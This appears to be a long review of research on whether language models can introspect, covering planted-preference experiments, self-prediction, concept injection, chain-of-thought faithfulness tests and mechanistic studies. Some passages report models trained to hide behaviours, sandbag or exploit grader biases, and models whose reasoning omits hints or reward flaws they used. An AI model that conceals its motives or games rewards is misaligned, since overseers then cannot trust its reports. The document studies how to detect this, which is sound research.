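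Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 50 choices by each character. The models then made another 50 choices per character, and the researchers used regression to estimate the weights behind them, as in policy capturing with people. These estimated weights correlated .84 with the random weights for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training largely worked. The researchers then gave the models similar choices and asked them to state only how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

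The weights were random, so a model could not work them out from what most people want in a flat. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. To check this, the researchers asked the original models, which had not learned the new preferences, the same questions. Their answers correlated only .10 and −.01 with the weights the fine-tuned models were using.

A model could also have inferred its weights from its own earlier choices, as the observers did in Morris and colleagues' study of people. Plunkett and colleagues prevented this by asking every question in a fresh conversation, where the model couldn't see any of its earlier choices.

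Under these conditions, the reports correlated .54 with the measured weights for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then trained each model to report the correct weights for half of the characters, tested it on the other half, and repeated this with the halves swapped. The correlations rose to .74 and .75. Plunkett and colleagues compare this with the .80 that Morris and colleagues found in people, but the human figure is an average of separate correlations for each person, while each model's figure is a single correlation across the weights of all 100 characters.

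The same training also made the models' reports more accurate for preferences that the researchers had not planted. The models made choices for 100 new characters, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would choose, based on their own assumptions about what each character would like. The correlation between reported and measured weights rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini.

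Because this part of the experiment doesn't use random weights, common sense about Jean Valjean could guide both the model's choices and its reports. The two would then agree even if the model knew nothing about how it chooses. Some of the improvement may also come from learning how to use the scale. A model that answers "80" for price because price matters a lot will look badly wrong when the correct answer is −80, since the character wants a low price. Training on examples with minus signs could correct that misunderstanding.

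### Choosing well before reporting well

Researchers can't look inside GPT-4o because OpenAI doesn't publish its weights, so Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026). They left each model's original weights unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the outputs of the model's layers. They trained it on choices but not on reports.

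For the largest model, Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion weights, they compared two stages of training:

| Training step | Correlation of choices with the planted weights | Correlation of reports with choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | .82 | .25 |
| 3,000 | .92 | .83 |

At step 1,000 the model had most of the skill but described it badly. Over the next 2,000 steps its choices improved slightly, and its reports became accurate although it was never trained to report. People in Stanley, Mathews and colleagues' control task also performed well for some time before they could give useful advice.

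The reports were moderately accurate before training. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the untrained model used common sense both to choose and to describe its choices. Training replaced the sensible preferences with random ones, and the reports became less accurate before they improved.

Smaller Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, eventually chose about as well as the largest one, but the accuracy of their reports never recovered. The reports of the 4-billion and 8-billion models even correlated negatively with their choices, and nobody has established why. Success at the task is therefore weak evidence that a model can describe what it is doing.

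The delay doesn't occur in every large model. Atkinson and colleagues also trained versions of Gemma 4, another open model family, with 15 different settings. In some runs of the 31-billion-parameter model, choices and reports improved together. In all the other runs that produced good choices, the reports stayed poor, correlating .3 or less with the choices.

Early in training, Qwen3-32B did much better when it could write out its reasoning before reporting. Atkinson and colleagues measured this in only one run, and they don't say what the reasoning contained. The model may have tried out a few choices in its reasoning and inferred its weights from them. If so, it was observing its own choices, which the fresh conversations were supposed to prevent.

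### Where the model stores its preferences

Atkinson and colleagues looked for the layers that held the new preferences by switching off more and more of the adapter, starting from one end of the network or the other, and noting when the choices changed. The important layers were five or six layers earlier in the version from step 3,000 than in the one from step 1,000.

They thought where the preference was stored might explain why the reports differed. If the parts of the network that put information into words come fairly early, a preference stored in later layers can affect the choice but comes too late to affect the report.

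They tested this on Qwen3-14B, which reports its preferences poorly when all 40 of its layers are trained. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the model still learned to choose fairly well, and its reports became much more accurate. Training fewer layers also makes the adapter smaller, which might have explained the improvement, so they also tried training only the later layers. The correlation between reports and choices was then about zero or negative.

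This is better evidence than the comparison between training steps, because the researchers changed the location themselves. It doesn't explain why the preferences in Qwen3-32B moved to earlier layers when no one controlled the location.

### Detecting a good report without reading it

If a report is accurate because the model uses the same stored preference to choose and to report, the two tasks should depend on the same parts of the network. Atkinson and colleagues looked for this overlap in 32 pairs of small adapters. Both adapters in a pair learned one new character's preferences from the same data, but the researchers added one to Qwen3-32B as it was at step 1,000 and the other to the model as it was at step 3,000. All the resulting models chose well, but those using the later version reported much more accurately, with correlations above .9, compared with below .3 for those using the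 earlier version.

For each adapter, the researchers estimated how much each part contributed to choosing and, separately, to reporting. They compared the two lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the numbers are in the same proportions and 0 when no part contributes to both. If three parts contribute 3, 1 and 0 to choosing and 6, 2 and 0 to reporting, the similarity is 1. If instead only the third part contributes to reporting, the similarity is 0.

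The similarity averaged .34 for the accurate reporters and .08 for the inaccurate ones. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much performance on the other task recovered. Restoring the same amount took 8 to 12 times fewer parts in the accurate reporters than in the inaccurate ones.

A low score on this measure doesn't show that a model's report is wrong, because the scores of the two groups overlap. Using the measure doesn't require being able to read the reports, so a more reliable version would help when reports are in an unfamiliar format or describe something nobody can check.

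All 32 accurate reporters also came from one version of Qwen3-32B, and all 32 inaccurate ones came from another, so the difference might partly come from some other change between steps 1,000 and 3,000. The earlier version's reports were better for some characters than for others, so a comparison within that version alone avoids this problem. In that comparison, the similarity score correlated only .20 with accuracy (plausible range .01 to .38).

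### Tendencies learned from examples

Planted weights are a hard test because the model has to get hundreds of numbers roughly right. Betley and colleagues (2025), whose design Plunkett and colleagues adapted, asked about broad tendencies instead. They fine-tuned models on examples of behaviour, such as choices that favoured risk or avoided it. The models could then report with significant accuracy whether they were risk-seeking or risk-averse, although the examples never described the tendency and were not in the prompt when the models answered. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) mentions another of their findings, that models trained to write insecure code could report "The code I write is insecure".

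A simple change inside the model may be enough to produce such reports. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, induced this kind of self-description with the smallest possible type of adapter. They reproduced nearly all of the adapter's effect on behaviour by adding a single fixed direction to the model's activations. The self-description was also specific to each task rather than a general ability.

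This suggests how a model's self-report could be true without the model examining itself. If fine-tuning pushes all of a model's output towards ideas of risk, the model will pick the riskier bet and, when asked what it is like, will be more likely to say "bold" than "cautious". The report then matches the choices because the same push caused both.

### Predicting oneself better than another model can

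Nisbett and Wilson judged people's self-reports by whether an outside observer could do as well. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) applied a similar standard to language models in *Looking Inward*. They asked each model to predict features of its own answers to questions it hadn't yet seen in that conversation.

For instance, a model asked to continue the phrase "Early in 1931, the" might write "Kingdom of Nejd". In a separate conversation, the researchers describe the same task and ask what the second character of its answer would be. The correct reply is "i". They ask for a feature of the answer because the model could produce the whole answer by doing the original task. The model has to reply without writing out any reasoning first.

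Untrained models did about as well as someone who always gave the most common answer for that type of question. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, its accuracy on new kinds of material rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

The researchers then trained a second model to predict the first, using the same number and mix of examples. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o could predict it, even though GPT-4o was generally the stronger model. In another experiment, the researchers changed a trained model's behaviour by further fine-tuning, without telling it about the change, and its predictions followed the new behaviour.

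The ability is narrow. For some features, such as the third word of its reply, even the trained GPT-4o did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Models couldn't predict features of long answers, such as stories, and the training didn't help them with related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

The comparison with another model isn't decisive either. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* argues that two models trained on different data may differ in many ways, and that those differences could explain why the other model predicts less accurately. Llama might predict Llama well because the predictor resembles the model it is predicting, not because it introspects.

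Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may simulate themselves, working out the answer internally and then reading the feature off it. Similarly, typists judge the direction from one key to another better after typing both letters. As Plunkett and colleagues point out, such a simulation would tell us what a model will say but not why.

### Training a model to describe hidden behaviour

Companies that fine-tune models have reason to want good self-reports, because fine-tuning can produce behaviour that nobody intended or that someone has deliberately hidden. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single adapter that makes different fine-tuned versions of a model describe what they have learned.

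They first made several hundred versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour. One downplayed fire risks, for example, and another introduced errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained the adapter by adding it to one version after another and rewarding the correct description of each. Because they used the same adapter every time, the information that distinguished one description from another had to come from the version being described. In a second stage, they trained the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions to plausible but false ones.

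They tested it on four sets of models whose training differed from that of its own examples. Three of the sets came from earlier studies, and Shenoy and colleagues built the cipher models themselves by a published method:

| Models | Result with the adapter |
|---|---|
| 56 with hidden behaviours, trained not to admit them | An AI investigator succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% using the next-best tool |
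| 9 trained to comply with harmful requests in cipher | The reports revealed the compliance at least once for 7 models |
| 1 trained to exploit the biases of an automatic grader | It admitted 16 of 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter |
| 2 trained to hide some of their abilities | 33.0% of answers claimed deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for similar models without that behaviour |

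The investigator in the first test could make ten guesses about each model, so the 59 per cent figure does not measure the accuracy of a single report. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

The reports were often incomplete. None of the models in the second test mentioned the cipher. The model in the third test never reported that it was trying to please the grader, the aim behind all its separate behaviours. A person might likewise list her habits accurately but miss the motive they share.

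False reports are a more serious problem. When a model has none of the behaviours used to train the adapter, the adapter tends to make it claim one of them, especially if it is the original model with no planted behaviour. In the last test, the models typically reported correctly that they would get a certain type of question wrong unless the user supplied a password, but the question type and password they gave were wrong and came from the adapter's training examples.

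The last row of the table shows that one such claim is weak evidence. If one model in ten hides its abilities and the percentages in the table apply to all models, a single claim of underperformance would raise the probability that a model is hiding its abilities from 10 to about 19 per cent. Asking many times and comparing how often different models make the claim would be more informative, but Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless models of the same kind for comparison. They accept that the adapter may have been responding to an unrelated feature that the two models shared with its training set.

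The adapter seems to bring out information the models already have. In a smaller Qwen3 model, a minimal adapter on a single layer achieved 69 per cent of the full adapter's performance. An adapter that small has little room to store facts about behaviour, so it more likely changes how readily the model describes itself. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that this is introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense.

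### Explanations that keep up with changing behaviour

Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour, so an explanation that was correct when training started may be wrong by the end. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model keeps repeating the old explanations or learns to describe its current behaviour.

In one of their tasks, Qwen3-8B answers multiple-choice questions that contain a hint such as "Hint: A". The researchers run each question with and without the hint to see whether the hint affects the answer. They then train the model to say what would happen without the hint. During training, they also penalise it for drifting from its original answers, although it still drifts a little.

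Suppose the original model answers A with the hint and B without it. It is then trained to explain that removing the hint would change its answer to B. By the end of training, the model answers B with or without the hint, so the correct explanation is now that removing the hint would not change its answer. A model that had memorised the explanations from training would still give the old one.

Where the two explanations differed, the trained model favoured the one that fitted its current behaviour 79 per cent of the time. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling, and they found it in two other tasks. In one, the model judged whether a storyteller had behaved badly and reported whether the framing of the story affected its verdict, and the figure was 82 per cent. In the other, it reported whether a user's stated role affected its decision to refuse a request, and the figure was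 63 per cent.

The effect disappeared without the penalty for drifting. Guo and colleagues think the training explanations must stay close enough to the model's current behaviour. When they deliberately corrupted the explanations for the hint task, coupling survived if at least 70 per cent were correct and collapsed at 60 per cent or below. But explanations from a different model, which agreed with Qwen3-8B's own in only 53 per cent of cases, still produced some coupling. An experiment that varied the speed of learning also contradicted their account, which they describe as incomplete.

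They ran a version of Binder and colleagues' comparison that deals with the objection about different models. Their outsider was a second copy of Qwen3-8B, which they trained on the first copy's answers and explanations. It explained the first copy's behaviour correctly 78.5 per cent of the time, while the first copy explained its own behaviour correctly about 88 per cent. Since the two copies started out identical, a general difference between model families can't account for the gap.

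The model also explained behaviour that it had never practised explaining. Guo and colleagues taught it answers to nonsense questions without giving it any explanations for them, and it then explained those answers correctly 90.5 per cent of the time.

To look for a connection between answers and explanations inside the network, the researchers copied activations from one question into another. Copies that moved the answer usually moved the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of .89. In the model trained without the penalty, the correlation was .53.

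Each model learned to answer one form of question about one kind of cue, so nobody knows whether this training would make it better at explaining anything else. The method also needs behaviour that varies. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request whatever the user's role, it can score well by always saying that the role makes no difference.

### Stored knowledge or inspection

A model might report its preferences accurately by examining the process behind a choice, or by stating what it learned about those preferences in training. People do the latter when they say they dislike coriander without tasting any.

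Plunkett and colleagues didn't test which of these their models were doing. Their training examples describe what the model would choose if it were Macbeth, which makes it quite plausible that the models were reporting stored knowledge. A model may have learned that Macbeth dislikes large flats much as it learned other facts about him, and it could report this without any knowledge of itself.

The layer-freezing experiment also fits the idea that the model draws on stored knowledge better than the idea that it has a general ability to examine its own decisions. Qwen3-14B reported its preferences well only when training had put them in the earlier layers, although preferences in the later layers also guided its choices. A model that could examine its own decisions should be able to report both.

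An accurate report might not depend on the preference that drives the choices. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) describes this concern, which Morris and Plunkett raised in 2025. A model could store two records of a preference that happen to agree, and use one to choose and the other to report. If its choices later changed, its report might stay the same. Atkinson and colleagues call such a model a correct confabulator. The overlap they found between choosing and reporting makes this less likely for the accurate reporters as a group, but the two would also overlap if both used the same stored fact.

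Introspective coupling is stronger evidence against a fixed description, because the explanations tracked changes that the training examples didn't mention. Self-simulation could still produce these explanations. The model could work out an answer while ignoring the hint, then compare it with the answer it would give with the hint. This would correctly identify the hint as a cause, but wouldn't reveal how the hint had its effect. Guo and colleagues checked the model's claim by removing the hint.

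Questions about the network's internal events would be harder to answer from stored knowledge. Some language models process each word with only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. Geiping trains these models to answer questions such as which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat" in an earlier message, and reports that they can learn to do so. Researchers can check the answers against the network's own record. In a model with 256 experts per layer, a random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right.

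## Language models reporting how they reached an answer

A language model can learn a lasting preference and later state it. But it computes each answer anew, so what it learned in training is a poor guide to how it reached a particular answer. To check a model's account of how it reached an answer, researchers have to find out what the network computed.

### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing any working. They found two paths that run through the network at the same time:

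- One path estimates the size of the answer. It starts from rough values, such as "about 36" and "about 60", and arrives at a sum of about 92.
- The other path finds the last digit. It responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9, and gives a sum ending in 5, like an entry in a memorised table.

Later layers combine the results to get the answer, 95, which is the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5. Neither path carries a 1 from the units to the tens.

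When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school. According to its description, it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. A child who followed this description would get the right answer every time, so the description does well on reproduction and transfer, and fails only on faithfulness.

The model's training explains the mismatch. A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, and when people explain addition, they nearly always describe carrying. Training therefore favours weights that produce this explanation. It also favours weights that produce "95" after "36 + 59 =", whatever method they use, and nothing in training checks whether that method matches the explanation. Anthropic accounts for the mismatch in much the same way. The model's explanation also fits the pattern Nisbett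 and Wilson described, since anyone who knew only the sum and the answer could have given it.

Other models also seem to add without carrying digits. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. A number's height on the helix can give its size, and its position around the centre can give its last digit. The models appear to add by combining rotations, as on a clock. On a ten-hour clock, moving nine hours forward from 6 ends at 5, which is the last digit of 6 + 9 = 15.

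The account of Claude 3.5 Haiku is simplified, because the researchers traced the paths using a more readable approximation of parts of the network, which may miss some of what the original does. But the approximation would have to be badly wrong for the schoolbook answer to be right. The result undermines a model's reports about methods it carries out silently while producing a single word. It has less bearing on working that the model writes down before it answers.

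### Written reasoning and the hint test

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", that text becomes part of the input for everything it writes next, so it may really use the schoolbook method. This resembles thinking aloud, the kind of report Ericsson and Simon trusted most. But the text can leave out something that affected the answer, or justify an answer the model would have given anyway.

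Researchers can test for omissions by planting a cue:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask the question again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. If the model now answers C, the hint probably changed its answer.
4. They check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of whether models' explanations mention the cues that influenced their answers. The researchers showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, then asked a new question. The models became more likely to choose A. One question was whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting from "outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without the pattern, a model explained correctly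 that the phrase refers to football's 18-yard box. When the pattern favoured "implausible", it explained that the phrase probably came from another sport. Another cue, a user's remark suggesting a wrong answer, had a larger effect and lowered GPT-3.5's average accuracy across 13 tasks by about 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations of biased answers, and only one mentioned the cue.

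Those models had no special training in reasoning. Chen and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), tested two that did, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space. Rewarding Claude for correct answers made its reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another.

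Chen and colleagues also trained models on six tasks with a deliberate flaw that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer suggested by a hint. The models learned to exploit it more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned the flaw less than 2 per cent of the time.

These results mainly undermine the use of written reasoning to show that something did *not* influence an answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning failed to mention it about three times in four. A mention of the hint is much better evidence that the model used it, since the model had little reason to bring it up otherwise. The test is also harsh on written reasoning, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything. When a problem is too long to solve in one step, the model needs its written working, so important steps are harder to leave out.

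Models can also learn to report hints, as Guo and colleagues' model did. But that model was trained on this kind of hint, and its success doesn't make other models' reasoning more reliable.

### Four criteria for introspection

The hint test compares a report with the model's behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, compared reports with the model's activations, and set four criteria that a report must meet to count as introspection:

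- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description depends on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a "transformer-based language model" is right, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training.
- Internality: the state affects the description inside the network, not through text the model has already written. A model that keeps mentioning the sea could conclude from its own output that it is preoccupied with the sea.
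- Metacognitive representation: the network registers that it is in the state before it puts the state into words.

The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that the word "love" becomes more likely, then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and the stimulation supplies "love". The sentence is accurate and depends on an internal state, but the network may not have registered that state before it produced the word.

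Lindsey therefore asked models whether they noticed an unexpected thought. Pushing a model towards the word "love" isn't enough to make it answer "yes". This is indirect evidence that the models met the fourth criterion, which Lindsey doesn't claim to have shown directly.

### Planting a concept

Lindsey's experiment, called concept injection, worked as follows:

1. Record the activations in one layer when the model has read "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for other words. This leaves a direction that stands for bread, much like the concept directions in AlphaZero.
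2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject thoughts into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. Add the direction to the activations in that layer while the model reads the question and answers.
4. Run the same conversation with nothing added, as a control.

An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time across 50 words. In 100 control trials, the commercial Claude models never claimed to detect a thought. That result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent.

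To check whether the injection made the model say "yes" to anything, Lindsey asked it unrelated questions that it normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

Most trials failed. After an injection of "ocean", the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injected direction had clearly affected the text, but the model did not report detecting it. At high strengths the concept dominated the response. After an injection of "vegetables", for example, the model remarked that fruits and vegetables "are good for me". The wording of the question also affected the results. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining about injections, 2 answers in 50 suggested that it had noticed the concept.

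Even successful answers often contained details that nobody could check, such as a description of a thought as "overly intense". Lindsey warns that such descriptions may be confabulated. The experiment supports only the model's report that something was present and, in the successful trials, its identification of the concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with swapped photographs. He inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", as if it were the model's own reply, and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 called the word an accident. But when he also added the direction for bread to the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. It was evidently comparing the reply with its earlier activations. This is some evidence that a model can report whether it intended an output, but not that it can explain why.

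### Noticing without naming

A model may use different processes to detect a concept and to name it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither gave a false alarm in a total of 80 control trials. At the best layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 54 per cent of its coherent answers, but it named the concept correctly in no more than 14 per cent at any layer. For Llama, the highest figures were 32 and 13 per cent.

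"Apple" made up 74.8 per cent of Qwen's wrong guesses about the injected concept, and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 per cent. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should often have been close to it, such as "sea" for "ocean".

Two further results suggest that correct names come from the injection continuing while the model answers. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, it claimed detection about as often, but for injections in the middle and later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct names also came later in the answer, after 15 to 43 words on average depending on the layer, compared with about 12 for wrong guesses. An injection that continues during the answer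 keeps making the concept's name more likely, and the name may eventually become more likely than "apple". Some of Lindsey's 20 per cent could therefore be real detections followed by names that the injection supplied.

Reports of detection also need caution, because at many layers Qwen was just as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection. Lederman and Mahowald then concentrated on layers where this didn't happen, but even there, with one setting, an injected Qwen agreed 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect an injection in itself more often than it agreed to any of these, so Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that the models introspect to some degree. They compare the result to Nisbett and Wilson's picture of people, who correctly sense that something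 has happened but invent an account of what it was.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found signs that a model retains information about an injected concept after the injection stops. They injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed the first part of a conversation, then asked the model whether a concept had been injected. At first the injection made almost no difference, and the probability of "yes" was 0.3 per cent. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, the probability rose to 39.9 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent without an injection.

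They also asked the model to choose the injected concept from a list of nine. With the most favourable prompt, the probability of the right choice was 99.9 per cent for programming, 89 per cent for death and 86 per cent for truth, but the model never identified cats or bread. The successes count against the idea that the network registers a disturbance but not which concept caused it. However, the researchers read these choices from a layer near the end of the network, and the signal weakened before the output. Lederman and Mahowald object that an injected concept can leave lasting traces that make its own name more likely, even if the network doesn't recognise that anything was injected. On either view, a model's claim that it detects something is more trustworthy than its account of what it detects.

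### Unusual states and unusual prompts

Even a model that reports "I detect an injected thought" may be overstating what it detected. In Lindsey's design, the trials with an injection are the only ones where the model's state is unusual, so a model that detects only that something is unusual would get the same score. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated these possibilities by adding a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone but put a line in the prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept.

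Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when the only choices were an injection or nothing, but they often classified the obsession prompts as injections too. When Singh and colleagues added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Similarly, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that their model did about as well when the prompt wrongly described the intervention as a change to its weights.

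This undermines models' reports about the source of an unusual state. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show the models have no access to their states, and they couldn't test the Claude models Lindsey had used. A person may also notice that she feels strange without knowing whether the cause is a drug or bad news.

Singh and colleagues require more than a correct report as evidence of introspection. They want evidence that the network represents something *about* its own representations. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. It would often be right, but few people would call it introspection. Researchers can't distinguish such a rule from self-monitoring by accuracy alone, so they have to look at how the network produces its report.

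### The parts of the network that produce the report

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave each of three smaller open models a list of ten words and injected a concept into the activations at one of the words, or at none. The model had to answer with that word's label or "none". Because the researchers looked only at the first word of the answer, the model couldn't have been reading its own output, and they didn't need another model to interpret the reply.

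The table gives results for words labelled 0 to 9 in order, so guessing the position at random would be right 10 per cent of the time.

| Model | Correct position when a concept was injected | Correct "none" when nothing was injected | Correct position when a random direction was injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48% | 97% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 70% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84% | 93% | 0% |

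Zou and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. Attention heads bring information from earlier words to the point where the model is writing. They found "gate" heads in the middle layers, which affect whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer, which help determine which position it reports.

A test of these roles copied the heads' outputs from one run into another. When the gate outputs came from a run with an injection at one position and the router outputs from a run with an injection at another, the models named the router's position in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the gate's in 3 to 5 per cent. When the gate outputs came from a run with no injection, the models usually answered "none", even if the router outputs contained the location.

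Zou and colleagues argue that this meets Lindsey's four criteria, though their evidence for the fourth is indirect. If an injection translated directly into a report, the location alone should have been enough to produce one. Instead, the network processes information about its own state and then regulates whether to express it. They call this a "functional metacognitive interpretation", which describes what the mechanism does without making any claim about awareness.

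The copying experiments are good evidence that the reports depend on internal events, but weaker evidence for self-monitoring in Singh and colleagues' sense. A burglar alarm can have one circuit that controls whether it rings and another that displays a room number, without having any representation of its own circuits.

Zou and colleagues use the random directions to argue that the models don't simply detect anything unusual. A random disturbance of the same size produced hardly more position reports than no disturbance. But the comparison favours the concepts, because the researchers chose the 300 that the models located best from a large vocabulary and didn't screen the random directions.

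Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, also give a reason for doubt. They asked OLMo 3 32B, another open model, which of nine sentences they had altered, and it was right 89.6 per cent of the time under the best conditions. Half of the injections were random directions rather than concepts, so even if the model located every concept, it must have located at least 79 per cent of the random directions. The test had no "none" option, so a model may be able to locate a random disturbance that it wouldn't report unprompted.

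Rubin and colleagues also show that a network carries some of this information even before training. They trained a probe, like those used on AlphaZero, to find the altered sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. When OLMo's weights were still random, the probe was right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for chance. Early in training, the probe reached 98 per cent while the model's own answers were still no better than chance. An injection evidently leaves a trace that is easy to find, so a model may learn to report the injection's position without learning anything about the rest of its computation, such as how it adds.

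Success also depends heavily on the conditions. When Rubin and colleagues injected the directions six layers later, OLMo's accuracy fell from 89.6 to 37.7 per cent. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether eight open models of up to 15 billion weights could tell that their computation had been altered, and none did better than chance. For a random pair of one altered and one unaltered trial, the model's report would point to the altered one 50.07 per cent of the time. Zou and colleagues used models that were no larger, but they chose the layer, strength and concepts that worked best for each model.

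The information was present in Ferrara's models too. In the two models where he tested this, a probe detected the alteration with 75 and 95.8 per cent accuracy. A comparison model trained specifically to report such changes was almost perfect. One model without this training gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but expressed less confidence when its computation had been altered. A model's failure to report a state is therefore poor evidence that the state left no trace.

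### Whether an outsider could do as well

In the injection experiments, the prompt is the same whether or not the researchers inject anything, so no one could work out the right answer from the prompt alone. Other experiments lack this safeguard. Ji-An and colleagues, for example, recorded a model's activations as it read sentences and used them to give each sentence one of two labels. They then showed the model some labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. It often succeeded, and they took this as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

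Singh and colleagues found a simpler explanation, which is that a model could learn some of the labels from the sentences themselves. The sentences described actions, such as telling a baby that one loves her or hates her, and these labels largely followed whether the action was wrong. When the researchers constructed labels that still came from the activations but no longer matched the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always choosing the more common label.

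Another experiment asked models to predict how strongly they held a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. The models chose correctly among three answers 42 to 54 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only two names from each case, such as "France" and "Rome", and it scored 50 to 57 per cent. Correct labels are therefore weaker evidence of privileged access, because the models could have worked them out from the input.

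A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so researchers can measure whether it gives "The keys are on the table" a higher probability than "The keys is on the table" without asking it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), by Song, Hu and Mahowald, compared these measurements with the answers 21 open models gave when asked which sentence was better. The answers were usually right, but a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. The models seem to have answered from knowledge of English that other models share, rather than from their own probabilities.

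This result undermines reports that begin "I find this sentence more natural" as evidence about the particular model giving them. It is compatible with Guo and colleagues' finding that a model explained its own behaviour better than an initially identical copy could. Their model had practised explaining itself, while Song and colleagues tested whether such an ability had appeared without practice.

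In a second paper, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues turned the comparison into a definition. They propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They applied this to temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. A model may correctly infer from its own wild text that its temperature is high, but anyone who read the text could do the same. The model's report can meet a looser definition of introspection, because the temperature caused the text that led to the report, but still fail this one.

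Whether a model's report of an injection meets this definition depends on what the outsider is allowed to see. An outsider who sees only the prompt can't match a model that detects an injection, but one who can read the activations can do better than the model with little computation. Rubin and colleagues' probe found the altered sentence 99.1 per cent of the time, compared with 89.6 per cent for OLMo. For anyone who can read a model's activations and wants to know whether they have changed, a probe is currently a better source than the model's own report.
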